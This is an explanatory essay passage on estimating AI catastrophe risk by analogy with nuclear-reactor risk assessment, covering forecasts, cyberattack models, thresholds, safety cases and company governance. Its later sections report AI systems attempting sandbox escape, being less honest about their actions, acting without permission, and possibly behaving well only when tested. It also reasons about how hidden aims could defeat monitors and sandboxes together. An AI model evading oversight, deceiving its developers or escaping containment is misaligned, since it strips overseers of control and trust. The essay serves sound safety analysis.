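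The Forecasting Research Institute released the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would, after this one result, put 79 percent of their trust in the specialists. But across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate.

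In a spring 2026 round, FRI asked its panel about the longest software task that an AI system could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this length to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, so the next few years should help show which group has judged the pace better.

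Faster progress would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe only through the part of the estimate that depends on pace. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and take the FRI panel's 2 and 10 percent for catastrophe by 2100. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance would estimate the total at 3.6 percent. If the record persuaded them to raise that chance to 60 percent, the total would be 6.8 percent. Evidence about pace could never raise it above 10 percent, because that figure is itself an opinion that no forecast about mathematics or software has tested. Experts might underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how often capable AI kills people. Rasmussen's team made a similar extrapolation from switches and meters to a whole reactor.

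Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to being proved wrong. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent can be tested, but only very slowly. If someone considered it and a rival estimate of 0.1 percent equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability they gave his estimate only from 50 to 47 percent. Williams's estimate of 70 percent within three years is much easier to test, since three safe years would lower that probability from 50 to 23 percent. But his estimate assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If either happens, three safe years will count for little against it, just as engineers could set aside Fukushima because the wave exceeded the plant's design basis.

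## Risk models, thresholds and safety cases for AI

Several groups have tried to improve on bare figures like Hubinger's by estimating AI risk the way reactor analysts estimate accident risk, from chains of smaller events. Governments and AI companies have also adopted risk thresholds and safety cases from older industries. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or add safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

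### Bands in place of failure rates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), from the research group Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the most direct adaptation of reactor methods. In it, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues explain why an ordinary fault tree does not fit AI. An engineer can list a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A modern AI system has no such parts. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can test them one at a time the way a plant tests its pumps. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

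Their method therefore does not use failure rates. Assessors examine four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They look for harm the system could do by being either good or bad at something. They trace paths forward from the system's features to the harm and backward from the harm to the features, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees. Then they assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, write down their assumptions, and enter the results in a workbook that combines them into a report card.

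Wide bands are more honest than an unsupported precise figure, but they allow very different estimates of the same risk. Suppose an assessor puts the annual chance of a harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and its death toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected toll is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year. A colleague who chooses the next band up on both scales gets 100 to 10,000. The written assumptions help a reviewer see why the two differ. Measuring how often assessors differ that much would require giving several teams the same AI system to assess, as the organizers at Ispra did with reactor problems.

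### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are an easier subject than human extinction because criminals carry them out every day and some victims report what they lost. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, modeled nine types of attack in six steps:

1. They divided cyberattacks into types and, with advice from four security experts, chose nine to model.
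2. They described each type by four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely a try is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They split the chance of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.
3. They estimated the factors for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from reports on past attacks, and an expert reviewed the values.
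4. They chose tests of how good AI systems are at hacking. Cybench consists of problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
5. They asked experts how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on those tests.
6. A computer drew random values from the experts' ranges many times and combined them, which gave a spread of yearly damage for each type of attack.

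The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same. They describe ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 60% |
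| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 6% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $30 million | $130 million |

No single factor more than doubles, but the expected damage more than quadruples. The layout also helps a security team decide what to fix. For example, bringing the chance of an attacker getting into the network back down to 30 percent would cut the expected damage with AI by a quarter.

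In seven of the nine real models, the AI systems available at the time raised expected damage compared with having no AI. Systems that could solve every problem in the two tests would raise it much further. No single factor accounted for the increase in all the models.

These results rest on little evidence from human experts. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine types of attack. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the real ones about probabilities, but they often gave lower figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They also gave narrower ranges, which is no reason to trust them more, since the soil engineers who misjudged the embankment gave narrow ranges too. The real experts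 disagreed most about the hardest test problems, which matter most for judging future AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that specialists could find where they disagree, which is hard when everyone describes the risk in words.

### Estimating without failure data

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list what the field still lacks, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors, so the criticism comes from people who build such models. The paper concludes that reactor-style PRA has limited use for the most advanced AI, because analysts would have to identify the ways a system can fail before it fails.

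Test scores are one of three substitutes modelers have for failure rates. A score is evidence that a system has an ability, but not of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. AI systems may also recognize that they are being tested. Once a system solves every problem, its score stops rising, so a risk model that depends on the score won't reflect further progress.

Incident records are another substitute, but they seldom show whether an attacker used AI. The baseline in SaferAI's third step will also get harder to estimate as attackers adopt AI, because there may soon be few attacks without it to observe. That leaves expert judgment, which Jackson and colleagues consider usable but weak unless the experts have tests or incidents to calibrate on.

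They also found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form 45. Ignoring the links makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware example is uncertain by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the expected damage is uncertain by a factor of nine. If the same mistake about AI's abilities distorts all four, it is uncertain by a factor of 81. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with linked failures, and drawing random values by computer does not solve it unless somebody includes the links in the model.

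Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. These can represent links between events, but they can require many probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Experts would supply nearly all of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which are common in cyberattacks because attackers and defenders respond to each other.

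These AI risk modelers are less open to the charge of false certainty than the Reactor Safety Study's summary was. They print wide ranges, and SaferAI's group warns readers against relying on its figures. But Rasmussen's team also gave its upper bound in the main report, and the short version that officials needed left it out. A company or regulator summarizing an AI risk model could likewise leave out its ranges and warnings.

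### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

A regulator can use a risk estimate only if it knows what level of risk is too high. In 2024, most AI companies that had set limits based them on what their systems could do, not on how much harm was likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these limits capability thresholds. For example, a company might have to add safeguards once its AI system can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The paper recommends that companies also define risk thresholds and use them to set the capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds day to day, because risk is much harder to measure.

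A risk model like SaferAI's could link a limit on damage to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts up to $100 million a year in expected damage from one type of attack. A model estimates the damage at $60 million if AI solves 20 percent of the problems on a hacking test and $130 million if it solves 40 percent. The capability threshold should then be about 33 percent. But if the true damage is twice the estimate, AI exceeds the limit before it solves 20 percent of the problems. If the true damage is half the estimate, AI that solves 40 percent is still well within the limit. An error of a factor of two is small for estimates like these, so for now such a threshold would be mostly a matter of judgment.

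The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, similarly found that nobody had rigorously justified the specific quantities in the thresholds companies had already written. She also pointed out that thresholds for single systems might miss catastrophes that several AI systems cause together or that one system contributes to indirectly.

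### Who decides how much harm is too much

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The definition is a public value judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only catastrophes that killed more than 800 million people, a threshold 16 million times as high. Under California's definition, a single event that kills 60 people counts, while 1,000 events that kill ten people each do not, although together they kill 10,000. Treating 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion amounts to $20 million per death. In 1980 the NRC's advisers suggested up to $5 million for each weighted early death.

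The same numbers appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to some members of Congress in 2026. *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian article based on a Politico story, reports that the bill would have let the government act against an AI system only if the system posed a foreseeable and immediate risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. None of the AI incidents known by then had done that much harm. The bill would also have let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the pay did not depend on the results.

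Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, told critics of the draft that the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a dangerous system, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. He agreed that parts of the draft could be better. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino also defended overriding some state laws by pointing to the Atomic Energy Act, which puts the federal government in charge of nuclear safety. Mowshowitz thought the draft was far too weak to justify overriding state laws.

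In Europe, companies have more say over the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to using state-of-the-art methods to model and estimate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on one. The code also allows estimates in words instead of numbers, and it leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers and justify which ones it will accept.

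| Rule | Who says which harms count | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goals for reactors | The regulator | The regulator, after public comment |
| EU code of practice | The code, which names some risks, and the developer | The developer, with a justification |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | The developer, in a framework it must publish |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, on Anthropic's suggestion | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

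Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to the company's thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Companies may have good technical reasons to move a threshold, since the early ones were guesses. But TVA's recalculation at Watts Bar raised the same difficulty, and in this case the company changes the threshold as well as the risk estimate.

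In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would take part of this power away from companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training advanced systems or using them internally, the government could block systems it judged unsafe, and companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before going further. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A better risk model would not settle their disagreement, which resembles the one over nuclear power in 1977, when the Ford Foundation panel compared average outcomes and UCS refused to accept the worst one.

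### Ratings in words

Few developers publish a calculated probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's August report instead gives verbal ratings to a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that affects the system's behavior everywhere. If such misalignment exists, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

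A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" to mean 75 percent would get one chance in 4,000 that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. A reader who takes them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent would get one chance in 44. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would lower both figures by an amount that again depends on the reader.

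Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" judgment with four weaker claims, for example that its experience with earlier models makes hidden misalignment unlikely. Four reasons to doubt hidden misalignment can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But they could all fail together if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. Another of its claims is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Lewis's reviewers were divided in 1978 over this kind of assurance of completeness.

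According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for smaller hazards, such as AI tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its own models. Critics of reactor PRA had long wanted analysts to learn from operating experience in this way. But because the ratings are not numerical, outsiders cannot tell whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

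Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. METR may have had other evidence for agreeing.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is safe, and critics can challenge any step of the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply them to AI, equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore includes, by definition, a judgment about what is acceptable, which is hidden in the word "safe" unless the developer states it separately.

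British nuclear operators have long had to write safety cases, but the method has failed badly in Britain at least once. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had recently completed its safety case. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that they had missed the hazards behind the fire, largely because everyone assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. Like Gilbert's memo for the Reactor Safety Study, the safety case started from a conclusion.

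OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI system learns from rewards for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. Its recommendations include written dissents, approval by senior leaders, outside audits, and the ability to pause and undo training. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants monitors that can halt a run automatically and records that an AI system can't alter. The guidelines do not cover the use of a system after training.

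Mowshowitz called this a good list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but did not think completing it would prove a sufficiently advanced AI system safe. One of his objections was that a list of remaining risks covers only the risks somebody thought of, which is the completeness problem again. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Analysts in the NRC's precursor program similarly study events that could have damaged a core but did not.

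By November, OpenAI said it had put safety cases into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before an AI system moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking claims, including the claim that training did not reward the AI for working against its developers.

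Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavorable, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Still, Apollo will examine systems during development, whereas Lewis's group could not examine the Reactor Safety Study until three years after it was finished.

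### Deadlines, pledges and switched-off filters

The four factors in SaferAI's models describe attackers and their victims but not the company that builds the AI, whose managers decide whether the safeguards are in place. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no technical choice about an algorithm can make it safe by itself. He drew on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in automated systems, and wanted analysts to include the setting in which people use the system and the institutions around it. Jackson and colleagues accept part of this, since they want to model the AI together with its tools, users and targets, but management is harder to model, as it is for reactors.

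Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that since July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which AI systems under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, so safeguards the companies had counted on did not hold.

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest systems during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. The account comes from employees who spoke anonymously, though the reporters saw the messages. Freudenburg's theory would predict both the warning and the answer. The bad news did reach the executives here,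 so the failure was in how they responded.

A safeguard can also be missing without anyone deciding to take a risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that the company downgraded its own February verdict. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests but 1 percent of all traffic bypasses it, about twice as many dangerous requests get through, assuming that traffic is as dangerous as the rest. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the public, so the real effect may have been much smaller. Lochbaum found the same mistake in reactor studies, whose analysts assumed that equipment met its requirements.

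Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its AI systems need, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. The company removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the change, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed it among his reasons for doubting the company. In a PRA, a pledge to pause is a safeguard with its own failure rate. If outsiders had thought the company would keep its pledge nine times out of ten, and now think it would pause only four times in ten, the estimated chance that it goes ahead with inadequate safeguards would rise from 10 percent to 60 percent. The estimated risk on that path would be six times as high, although no technical fact about AI had changed.

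The counterargument is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But in November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks, and the company will decide in January whether to wait longer. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it also set a 14-day wait before researchers can use a newly trained model to work on the next one, and likened this to a control rod in a reactor. These steps are evidence that the company will slow down at times, but a reactor's control rods drop when conditions require it, even if the owner finds it inconvenient.

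Amodei also made an argument that supports the sociologists' case. He said the risk from AI depends on what its builders and their governments do, and he rejected the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a single probability of catastrophe from AI means little unless somebody states which safeguards, managers and laws it assumes. In Murphy and Paté-Cornell's model of management, the chance of failure likewise depends on how managers run the plant.

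David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken" in an essay summarized by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backups that one person's error can't cause a disaster. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and then fixing the problems that turn up guarantees failures, and that future failures may be too serious to learn from. Downer makes the same argument about reactors to explain why their builders can't follow the aviation industry's path. The nuclear industry has its own problems, as Davis-Besse showed, but it does have inspectors who can order a shutdown.

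The AI industry may also be copying the nuclear industry's self-policing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, much as American utilities did after Three Mile Island.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so its operating record is evidence about its future. AI developers replace their best systems within months, and a new one is not always safer. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more willing to go ahead without permission. The predecessor had been out for less than a month. One version's safe record may therefore be poor evidence about the next version's safety.

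AI is easier than reactors to study statistically in one respect, because a developer can run the same system through a dangerous situation thousands of times at little cost, whereas the Halden researchers had only 14 crews. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for tests, in 1.5 percent of test runs. Ten thousand runs would measure such a rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Carlsmith and the survey respondents did not have failure data of this kind. But the rate applies only to that version in that test, and nobody knows how well it carries over to situations the test's designers did not think of.

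The size of the worst accident is also harder to estimate for AI than for a reactor. A reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material, so Brookhaven's scientists could calculate a worst case in 1957 without knowing how likely it was. AI has no similar quantity, and estimates of the worst outcome range from a year of heavy insurance losses to human extinction.

The deepest difference between a reactor and an AI system is that the AI system may act on aims of its own. The pumps and valves in a fault tree have no aims, and the operators are trying to prevent an accident. Suppose three layers protect an AI test: training that teaches the system to behave, a monitor that checks its actions, and a sandbox. If each fails independently once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system has hidden aims and is good at pursuing them. The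 system would then be a common cause of failure in all three layers. If each layer fails half the time in that case, all three fail together about once in 8,000 times overall, or about 125 times as often.

A system that looks for gaps can also try repeatedly. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a hole in a sandbox, 50,000 attempts will almost certainly find one. The 1975 reactor study left out sabotage. That omission would be much worse in an AI risk model, because sabotage by the system is one of the main things the model has to cover.

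Security engineers handle intelligent adversaries by attacking their own defenses, and OpenAI has adopted the practice. It now trains its most advanced systems without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. The company can close any hole they find. If they find none, that is good evidence that the defenses would hold against equally capable systems, but much weaker evidence that they would hold against a more capable successor.
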